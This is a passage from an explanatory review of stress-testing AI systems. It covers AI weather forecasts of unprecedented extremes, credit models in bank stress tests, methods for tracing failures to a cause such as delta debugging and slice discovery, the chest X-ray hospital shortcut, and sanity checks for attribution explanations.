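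The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't make up for the missing cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released when water vapour condenses, so winds and pressure are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

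A flood in Dubai in April 2024 offered a natural test of the same idea. The area received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, had predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Many similar storms elsewhere in the training data had brought as much rain or more. The researchers therefore trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure.

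This is good evidence that GraphCast used rainfall from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered training data falsely showed even powerful storms bringing no more than 30 mm. In the cyclone experiment, by contrast, the training data contained no strong storms.

A model can still underpredict an event after training on stronger ones. GraphCast's training data included a similar storm that brought 126 mm in 12 hours, yet for five later storms that brought more than 90 mm, its five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60 mm. The researchers attribute part of the error to blurring, since neural networks tend to learn broad patterns better than small, sharp ones. Forecasts from a third model, FuXi, support this explanation. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The event was equally rare at both lead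 times, so rarity alone can't explain the lower forecast.

### Records broken after training

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models instead of retraining them. For each square of a grid covering the land outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke 162,751 of these records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring squares, so these are not independent events.

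The researchers compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, the AI models did better than HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather did better on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted too few records of all three kinds. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the old maximum. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less. The results for 2018 were similar.

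Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison is unfair. The AI models in it give a single forecast, and training them to minimise squared error makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 39 °C, so the model would not predict a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. A physics-based run simulates one possible outcome, so it may predict 42 °C.

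The objection explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but not why their errors were larger when a record occurred. On days that reach 42 °C, the average forecast is always 3 degrees too low. A single run drawn at random is right half the time and 6 degrees too low otherwise, so its average error is the same but its average squared error is larger. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage, such as its finer resolution or a different bias. The gap that Zhang and colleagues found was also widest at short lead times, when the possible outcomes differ least and averaging should matter least.

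A fairer test compares ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from two of Google's AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They also corrected the physics-based ensemble statistically for its past errors, as weather services often do. The table shows the range of results for forecasts from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

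| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Typical error of the ensemble average on records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 2.8–4.1 °C |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 1.4–2.9 °C |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 1.4–2.9 °C |

On these measures, the AI ensembles were far better than the raw physics-based forecasts but no better than the statistically corrected ones. They did better than both on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). In forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics-based score by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the statistical correction by 14%.

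The result also depends on which estimate of the actual temperature the researchers use. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The figures above use the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned both AI models. When the researchers used ERA5 instead, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble predicted records better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better, but 50 to 52% of station records were hotter than all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

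Newer AI models therefore predict record heat better than the work of Zhang and colleagues suggests, at least in one year. This doesn't show that they can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues don't claim it does. A record temperature for London may be ordinary in Seville, so a model can predict many local records by learning from hotter places, much as GraphCast did for Dubai. A heatwave hotter than any comparable one in the world would be a harder test.

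### How 2026 models forecast cyclones

AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved but remain biased. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested recent AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could compare. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, partly because its training data include ERA5, which understates cyclones' peak winds. The physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

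Google DeepMind therefore trained another model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as gridded weather data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Its error in wind speed three days ahead was 3.75 knots (about 7 km/h) smaller than that of a specialised US hurricane model.

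It also did better at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The researchers scored this by dividing the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. It scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models, but still had one false alarm or missed event for every correct warning.

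These are large improvements in forecasting storms that cause great damage. However, Alet and colleagues did not withhold the strongest storms from training, so their results don't show how the model would forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

### Scenario tests in banking

Bank supervisors also want to know what would happen in conditions outside recent experience, so they run stress tests. They write a severe but plausible scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a quarter. Models then project how many borrowers would default and how much a bank would lose. The bank passes if its remaining capital, as a share of its risk-weighted assets, stays above a threshold.

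Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. It has lent €150 billion, and a model projects that 8% of this will default in the scenario and that the bank will lose half of each defaulted loan. The projected loss is 150 × 0.08 × 0.5 = €6 billion. If the bank earns €2 billion over the same period and its risk-weighted assets don't change, its capital falls to €8 billion, or 8%. It passes if the threshold is 7%. But if 12% of the lending would default instead of 8%, the loss is €9 billion, the ratio falls to 5%, and the bank should have failed the test. The result therefore depends on how accurately the model links unemployment to defaults, and the data used to fit the model may not include such a recession.

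A reverse stress test starts from a failure and looks for scenarios that would cause it, much as adaptive stress testing looks for paths to a collision. The European Central Bank has run one on geopolitical risk, the subject of its *Preparing for the unknown* (2026).

During the pandemic, a credit model trained on earlier recessions would have predicted far too many defaults. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, but the government sent money to households and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments, so fewer borrowers fell behind than before the pandemic. For example, if a model has learned that 20% of borrowers who lose their jobs default, but support lowers the true rate to 5%, the model will predict 200 defaults among 1,000 such borrowers when only 50 occur.

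Some inputs also changed in meaning. A US law required lenders to keep reporting borrowers as up to date if they had been up to date before postponing their payments, so someone who was paying nothing could have a clean credit record. When the support ended, the relation between job losses and defaults could change again.

A scenario test of an AI credit model has to account for both kinds of change. The tester alters borrowers' incomes, debts and employment to match the scenario, runs the model on the altered records and compares its predictions with the expected defaults. Those expected defaults have to come from an explicit assumption, because no real borrower has lived through the scenario.

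*Stress-Testing AI Models*, by the consultancy Ankura, gives an example of what happens if the tester neglects this step. Ankura trained a model on consumer loans made before the pandemic, then tested it on records altered to simulate the pandemic. The model flagged 23,869 of 183,471 loans as likely defaults, up from 8,369 before the change. It caught 25% of actual defaults, up from 12%, but 40% of its warnings were correct, down from 53%.

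Ankura describes its scenario as including more defaults, but its published results contain 38,583 defaults both before and after the change. It seems to have made the borrowers poorer without changing which of them defaulted. If so, the test shows that the model reacts to lower incomes, but not whether the reaction is right. Many of the extra "false alarms" might have been correct in a recession without government support. A more useful test would compare the model's predictions on the altered records with at least two sets of outcomes, one for a recession with support and one for a recession without it.

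### Why adding noise doesn't test this

In the tests of damaged inputs, the tester made the input worse but the correct answer stayed the same. When an event is more extreme than the training record, the input can still be accurate, as were the measurements of Hurricane Lee and the record of a borrower who had lost a job. In these cases, the relation the model had learned between the input and the outcome failed or could fail.

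*Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) tests how random noise in the initial state of the atmosphere affects a hurricane forecast. Noise tests are useful because real measurements contain errors, but a forecast can be stable under noise and still be badly wrong. In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues started each forecast from 51 slightly different states. For Hurricane Lee, all the forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones wrongly agreed that the storm would weaken, so their agreement was not a sign of reliability.

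The researchers added random noise to the inputs of all 25 models during training because it kept the forecasts stable, but the models still needed examples of strong cyclones.

A weather model can in principle learn the right relation between inputs and outcomes from better data, because the laws of physics are the same in a Category 5 cyclone as in a weaker one. In lending, that relation can change. Training a credit model on the 2008 financial crisis would teach it how borrowers behaved then, and could make its predictions for 2020 worse.

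### Physical constraints, synthetic extremes and fallback models

Researchers often propose building physical laws into AI models to improve extrapolation, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In a real cyclone, the winds well above the surface closely match the pressure differences that drive them. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet broke this rule within about 200 km of the storm's centre, whether or not it had been trained on strong cyclones. The models trained on strong cyclones still forecast them fairly well, so breaking the rule was probably not the main reason the other models failed. Chalumeau and colleagues found that newer models reproduced the usual link between wind and pressure but still made the storms too weak, so physical consistency is not enough to make a forecast accurate.

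Adding artificial extremes to the training data is more promising, because the cyclone experiment showed how much strong examples matter. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) propose a way to produce such examples. They made small changes to the initial conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and ran a weather model forward. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They got similar results from four other hurricanes.

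Training on such storms would help only if they are realistic, and nobody has observed one to compare them with. Sun and colleagues note that generative AI models have not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data, and consider physics-based simulation a better source. In lending, an artificial recession has a further weakness because someone has to decide how many borrowers would default.

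The best evidence supports keeping a physics-based model alongside the AI. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, who worked on the comparison of record-breaking weather, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Alet and colleagues averaged WeatherNext Cyclones with the set of models that US hurricane forecasters already used. The combined forecasts of a storm's position were on average 28% more accurate than those of the existing set, and those of its wind speed were 6% more accurate. In forecasts further ahead, the existing set predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones did alone, so the older models still contributed useful information.

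Averaging an AI forecast with a physics-based one can still fail in an unprecedented storm. If the AI model predicts a pressure of 980 hPa and the physics-based model correctly predicts 940, the average of 960 makes the storm look too weak. Forecasters would do better to use the physics-based model alone, but they would need to know when to switch. A large disagreement between the two models could alert them, and Alet and colleagues found that their AI model's errors were only weakly related to those of physics-based models. A second AI model would be a poorer check, because Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events.

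Lenders have no equivalent of a physics-based model. When conditions change sharply, they can fall back on simple rules or loan officers' judgement. But a rule that tightened lending whenever unemployment rose would have made much the same mistake in 2020 as the model it replaced.

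## Tracing failures to a cause

A stress test produces a list of failing cases, but an engineer who wants to repair the system also needs to know what those cases have in common. Finding out usually takes five steps:

1. Reduce a failing case to the smallest set of conditions that still causes the failure.
2. Group it with similar failures.
3. Write a rule that describes the group.
4. Test the rule on new cases.
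5. Change the suspected cause and check whether the failure disappears.

A rule that describes when a system fails can hold on new cases without identifying the cause. If a classifier fails on X-rays from portable scanners, the cause may be the scanners' images or the sicker patients who need portable scans. Only a controlled change can show which it is. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* makes the same point about ordinary software, where a programmer proves what caused a failure by correcting the suspected cause and running the test again.

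### Reducing one failing case

Software engineers shrink failing inputs with an algorithm called delta debugging. It splits the input into parts, then tests each part alone and the input with that part removed. If a smaller input still causes the failure, the algorithm continues with that input. If none does, it splits the input more finely.

Suppose a lift system fails on a recording of eight passenger calls, and the failure needs both call 3 and call 6. Neither half of the recording contains both calls, so neither half fails. The algorithm moves on to quarters and drops calls 1 and 2, then calls 7 and 8. It then tries single calls, drops 4 and 5, and stops because removing either remaining call makes the failure disappear. Both calls are therefore necessary to this failure, but a different call might also have caused it on its own.

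Real recordings are much longer. The lift tests in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) can cover a whole day and thousands of passengers. In driving simulations, testers can remove the other vehicles one at a time and leave each one out if the failure still occurs without it. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares this technique to delta debugging.

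Many simulators and AI systems behave slightly differently on every run, which can mislead the algorithm. If a failure occurs in 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of passing even when the reduced input still contains everything needed to cause the failure. With four runs, the chance that all pass falls to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, but the test takes four times as long. Valle and colleagues therefore try reductions quickly, repeat runs only when necessary, and go back if a reduction turns out to be wrong. They also check that the reduced input causes the same kind of failure as the original, since a shorter test may fail for a different reason.

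They tried this on a lift system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The reduced inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the full ones, because they left out events that only added random variation.

### Finding groups with high error

A slice is a group of inputs that share a feature, such as X-rays of patients without a chest drain. Slice discovery algorithms look for slices with high error rates when nobody has labelled the feature. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage algorithm that needs only the inputs, the correct answers and the model's answers.

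The first stage converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A separate model, trained on pictures paired with text, gives similar numbers to pictures and phrases with similar meanings.

The second stage sorts the cases into groups that look alike and contain the same kind of error. Let zᵢ be the embedding of case i, yᵢ the correct answer and ŷᵢ the model's answer. The probability that the case belongs to group j is proportional to

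P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · [P(yᵢ | j) · P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ.

The algorithm starts with rough groups and calculates this probability for every case. It then updates each group's size, typical appearance and pattern of answers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The number γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance.

Suppose a classifier has missed a collapsed lung. Groups A and B are the same size, and 90% of patients in each have a collapsed lung. The classifier reports one for 90% of group A but 10% of group B. The missed X-ray looks twice as typical of A as of B. If γ is 0, only appearance counts, and the X-ray has a 67% chance of belonging to A. If γ is 1, the label and prediction count too, so the weights are 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for A and 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for B. The X-ray then has an 82% chance of belonging to B, which contains most of the missed cases.

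In the third stage, the algorithm describes each group. It takes the group's average embedding and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which leaves whatever is unusual about the group. It then compares the result with thousands of phrases and returns the closest one.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained at least one known weak group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and in others a feature such as a chest tube was correlated with the answer. Domino recovered 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it produced correctly named 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the type of fault.

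Domino therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the known faults, even though the scoring was generous. For each known fault, the scoring used whichever of Domino's groups matched it best, but an engineer looking for an unknown fault can't tell which group that is. For faults based on a correlated feature, sorting cases by type of error, such as false alarms and missed cases, worked better than Domino's grouping method. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security.

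Medical records can help trace failures to a cause. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted faults in chest X-ray classifiers and checked the ten most typical cases in the best-matching group their algorithm found. When the fault affected X-rays taken from the side, 62% of these cases had the planted feature if the algorithm used only images, and 91% if it used only the scanner's records. This test was easy because the records state the angle of view.

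When Liu and colleagues instead corrupted the labels of some frontal X-rays, the figure for scanner records fell to 36%. Frontal X-rays made up 67% of all the errors, so grouping was worse here than picking errors at random. The word "portable" best distinguished the failing group. It was a useful clue because portable scanners take frontal X-rays, but an engineer who took it literally would have blamed the scanner rather than the labels.

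### Checking a description on new cases

A description can fit every picture in a group of failures without identifying what makes the model fail. Suppose a model misses 20 stop signs that all stand in snow. It may still detect most other snowy stop signs, and the 20 may all be snowy only because nearly all the stop signs in the data are. To check whether snow is the problem, the engineer has to collect new pictures of snowy stop signs and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on stop signs in general.

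Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues ran this check on 180 descriptions in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They asked 15 people to look at groups of photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object and describe where the model did badly. They then tested each description on up to 40 photographs that matched it. People were right more often when they saw groups from Domino or a similar algorithm than when they saw randomly chosen errors. However, the number of pictures in a group that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was right, and different people often described the same group differently.

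Newer methods use language models to write the descriptions. In *VISLIX* (2025), one model explains each error, another summarises the explanations for a group, and an expert can edit the result. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by having a language model propose conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the condition, and the method keeps the condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend.

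The Apple researchers compared the results with 21 types of object-detection error that three experts had defined. The method returned 102 descriptions, 74% of which matched one of the experts' types, and it missed 10% of the types. An earlier method, HiBug2, missed 29% of the types and returned 3,666 combinations of tags, 36% of which matched a type. That is too many for an engineer to check by hand, whereas 102 descriptions is a manageable number.

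These error rates are probably too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that had proposed the descriptions, also judged them, and it only had to decide whether a description was related to one of the experts' types. The researchers had also removed every error that didn't belong to one of those types, so the data were tidier than an engineer's would be.

Language models can fail in their reasoning as well as in their answers. *TRUE* (2026) presents a method in which a language model names recurring faults in written reasoning. The method then uses controlled changes to estimate how much each fault contributes to wrong answers.

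### Searching for a readable rule

Adaptive stress testing, which uses a simulator to search for likely failures, returns individual sequences of events, each of which can contain hundreds of numbers. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) used a decision tree to group simulated near collisions between aircraft. Each branch of the tree is a logical statement about events over time, so every group comes with a readable explanation.

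Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, search directly for a rule that describes events leading to a collision. They write rules in signal temporal logic, which combines comparisons such as "speed is below 10" with words such as "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". The search starts with 1,000 random rules. It simulates events that obey each rule and gives the rule a better score if the events end in a collision and are likely to happen. It then keeps good rules, combines parts of them, changes other parts at random, and repeats this process for 30 rounds.

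The tests used a simulated car turning left across traffic or approaching a pedestrian crossing. The baseline was importance sampling, which makes unusual events more common.

| Situation | Rule | Collisions under the rule | Collisions in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, slow oncoming car | The oncoming car accelerates hard for the first 0.36 seconds | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| Left turn, fast oncoming car | The oncoming car signals or brakes hard at the start | 16.4% | 0.2% |
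| Crossing | The pedestrian walks on at an almost constant speed | 100% | 13% |
| Crossing, noisier sensors | The pedestrian accelerates at a fixed rate while the sensor misreads their velocity by 0.26 metres per second | 100% | 8% |

The most useful rule came from another left turn, in which the oncoming car signaled a turn but drove straight. This led to a collision in 99.4% of runs, from which an engineer can infer that the tested car relies too much on other drivers' signals. The rules for the crossing are less informative because they fix the pedestrian's acceleration at an exact value, and so describe little more than one path.

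A collision rate of 100% means the rule is sufficient for a crash in that simulator, but other events may cause crashes too. The search can use only the conditions the tester has given it, so it cannot find a rule involving glare if the simulator has no glare.

### Chest X-rays and the hospital shortcut

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

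The external test exposed a problem but didn't identify the cause. The Indiana patients were all outpatients, whereas most of the Mount Sinai images came from people too ill to travel to the radiology department. People had labelled the Indiana images, and software had labelled the others. Either difference could have affected the score.

One clue was that pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia network's AUC was also much lower within each hospital system, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, than on the two combined. Another network, trained to recognise the hospital system from the image, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. This showed that the hospital system could be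 identified from the images, but not that the pneumonia network used that information.

Zech and colleagues therefore varied the suspected cause. They built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
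|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about equally well everywhere. When the hospital predicted the disease, the network's score rose at the familiar hospitals but not in Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 images with pneumonia, so the scores in the last column are imprecise, but the rise at the familiar hospitals is too large to be chance. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital as a substitute for signs of disease.

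A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side helped reveal the hospital system. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

The same fault appeared early in the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained COVID-19 detectors the way other researchers had. The positive X-rays came from publications and websites and the negative ones from a single US hospital, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The detectors lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain, and simpler models lost as much. The drop remained when the researchers counted only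 patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 to a radiologist, so a mismatch in the labels was unlikely to explain it.

Attribution maps, which score how much each part of an image contributed to the model's answer, gave high scores to the side markers. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. About four of these raised the odds for the negative image more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds for the positive image more.

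The random patches are important because any clumsy edit might disturb a model. The result shows that a marker can decide the answer for a particular image, but a single pair doesn't show how often this happens. Zech and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, shows how the training data affected the network's overall performance, but not which part of any one image determined the answer.

An external test can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relies on it will still score well.

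Better data can prevent some of these faults. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Other shortcuts can remain, since DeGrave and colleagues' models also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere after training on X-rays from a single Spanish region. The title of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) indicates that newer systems have a related problem.

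### What the tests reveal about the model itself

These studies partly support the claim that stress testing makes systems more explainable. An engineer can learn when a system fails, such as when an oncoming car signals and then drives straight on. The engineer can also make a controlled change to an input to learn which part of it caused a particular answer, as with the side markers. However, neither finding describes the computation inside the model.

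Suppose two X-ray classifiers both change their diagnosis when someone swaps the side marker. One may have learned the shape of the marker's letter and the other the brightness of the corner. Testing both with a plain bright patch in the corner would distinguish them, but like the swap, it would show only how the output depends on the input, not how the network represents the marker or combines it with signs of disease in the lungs.

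A controlled change can also miss a real cause. If the marker and the position of the shoulders are each enough to produce a positive diagnosis, removing only the marker won't change the diagnosis, and a tester might conclude that the marker has no influence. Changing both would correct this mistake, but a tester would think to do that only if they already suspected that shoulder position mattered.

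To trace a failure further, testers need access to the system's intermediate results. *CB-SLICE* (2026) traces failures in models that first predict concepts that people have named and then base their answer on them. It finds the concepts that contribute most to the errors and groups the failing cases by their concept scores. The method can't be applied directly to an ordinary network without named concepts.

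Engineers can trace failures in a similar way in self-driving software with separate stages. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) describes a simulated car that detected a pedestrian but classified them as a stationary object. The car planned a path around the spot where the pedestrian stood and followed it correctly, but the pedestrian moved and the car hit them. The records rule out both a detection failure and a steering error. An engineer can then correct the classification, run the scene again and see whether the car still crashes. A single network that turns camera pictures directly into steering commands has no separate classification to correct.

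## Testing whether a system's explanations hold up

Many AI systems come with explanations of their outputs, and testers can stress-test these too. Some explanations are attributions, which score the parts of an input, often as a heat map over a picture. Others are written reasoning that a language model or a driving model produces along with its answer.

A stable explanation changes little when the input changes little. A plausible one makes sense to a person, and a faithful one reflects what actually determined the output. The COVID-19 detectors that relied on side markers show how an explanation can have one of these properties without another. A heat map that highlighted the metal marker would be faithful but implausible, because doctors don't use the marker to diagnose lung disease. A map that highlighted the lungs would look plausible but misrepresent how the detector reached its output.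 A program that traced the ribs on every X-ray would produce very stable maps, but they would contain no information about the detector.

Engineers need faithful explanations to find faults, but they have no correct explanation to compare them with. Testers therefore change the model, the input or the explanation itself, and check whether everything else responds as it should.

### How attributions work

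The simplest attribution is the gradient, which also guides calculated attacks. For the two-feature disease model, z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5, the gradient is (3, −2) for every patient. It shows how sensitive z is to each feature, but not how much each feature contributed to one patient's score. The method of integrated gradients estimates that contribution. It starts from a baseline input u, such as a black picture, and averages the gradient along the straight line from u to the real input x:

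contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − uᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between u and x.

For the patient with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and a baseline where both inputs are zero, the contributions are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0. They add up to 0.8, the difference between the patient's score (0.3) and the baseline's (−0.5). SHAP, which lenders often use, takes a weighted average of a feature's effect on the output over all combinations of the other features.

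Anyone can check these numbers by hand in a model with two features, but in a deep network, different methods can give different answers, and each may produce a convincing heat map.

### Randomising the model's weights

A model's weights contain what it has learned, so if a tester replaces them with random numbers, an attribution that reflects the model should change. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights in stages until all were random, then separately randomised one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also compared maps from a normally trained model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

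Some popular explanation methods failed when tested. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that the attribution maps from guided backpropagation did not depend on the model's weights or training data, although the method had done well on other measures. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that whether a method passes depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, even a random network's map may highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore put two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation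 passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient.

The verdict can also depend on how the tester compares the maps, so a tester who reports a single measure may pass a method that another measure would fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and tested the SplitLRP method. The ranking of the pixels barely changed (a correlation of about 1.00), so the method seems to ignore those layers. But the maps scored only 0.45 to 0.56 on SSIM, a common measure of how similar two pictures look, which suggests a large change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its tests because earlier work found that such scores can stay deceptively high after randomisation.

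*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a faulty program swaps the two scores in the disease model and reports (−2, 3). It would pass because its output would change whenever the weights changed, but it would credit each feature with the other's influence.

### Removing the cited evidence

In a deletion test, the tester removes features in order of attribution score, highest first, and measures how quickly the output changes. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order. If the attribution is faithful, the output should change faster than when the tester removes or adds features at random.

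*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports both tests on 30 products' sales records, drawn at random from 174,685. Masking inputs in order of their scores worsened the forecasts much faster than masking them at random, and the result held in five repeats. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about the model, but a random order is an easy standard to beat.

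*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied a similar test to networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the single location with the highest attribution score changed the network's next decision in about half of the steps. Three attribution methods did almost equally well on this measure, but they differed on which kinds of input mattered most. An engineer's choice of method could therefore affect what they think needs fixing.

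The researchers also repeated the test on networks with random weights. In one design, the trained network changed its decision only 1.7 times as often as the random one, compared with about 3.5 times or more in the other designs. Part of that network's response therefore came from its structure rather than its training.

Deletion can also mislead, because a picture with a grey hole is unlike anything in the training data. The output may change because the picture is strange, not because the missing part was important. DeGrave and colleagues controlled for this by swapping random patches on X-rays.

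An attribution can also identify the right features but get the direction of their effect wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores with the effects of altering 116 internal features of a language model. The scores correlated modestly with how much each feature mattered (0.26), but almost not at all with whether it pushed the output up or down (−0.05).

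### Explanations of loan decisions under attack

Stability tests compare explanations before and after a small change to the input. Baviskar (2025) ran one on US consumer loans from 2014 and 2015 in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*. Baviskar used the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, to split the loans into 166,027 from calm periods (VIX below 15) and 100,976 from turbulent ones (above 20). Baviskar trained a separate model on each group, then attacked each on 2,000 test loans by changing features by up to 0.1.

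The study's explanation-stability index is the average of three comparisons between the SHAP scores before and after the attack:

index = ⅓ · (cosine similarity + rank correlation + language model's rating).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two sets of scores are proportional, and rank correlation is 1 when they put the features in the same order. A language model also rates, from 0 to 1, how well the two explanations agree when written out in words.

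| | Calm markets | Turbulent markets |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before the attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC after the attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 99.9% | 99.7% |
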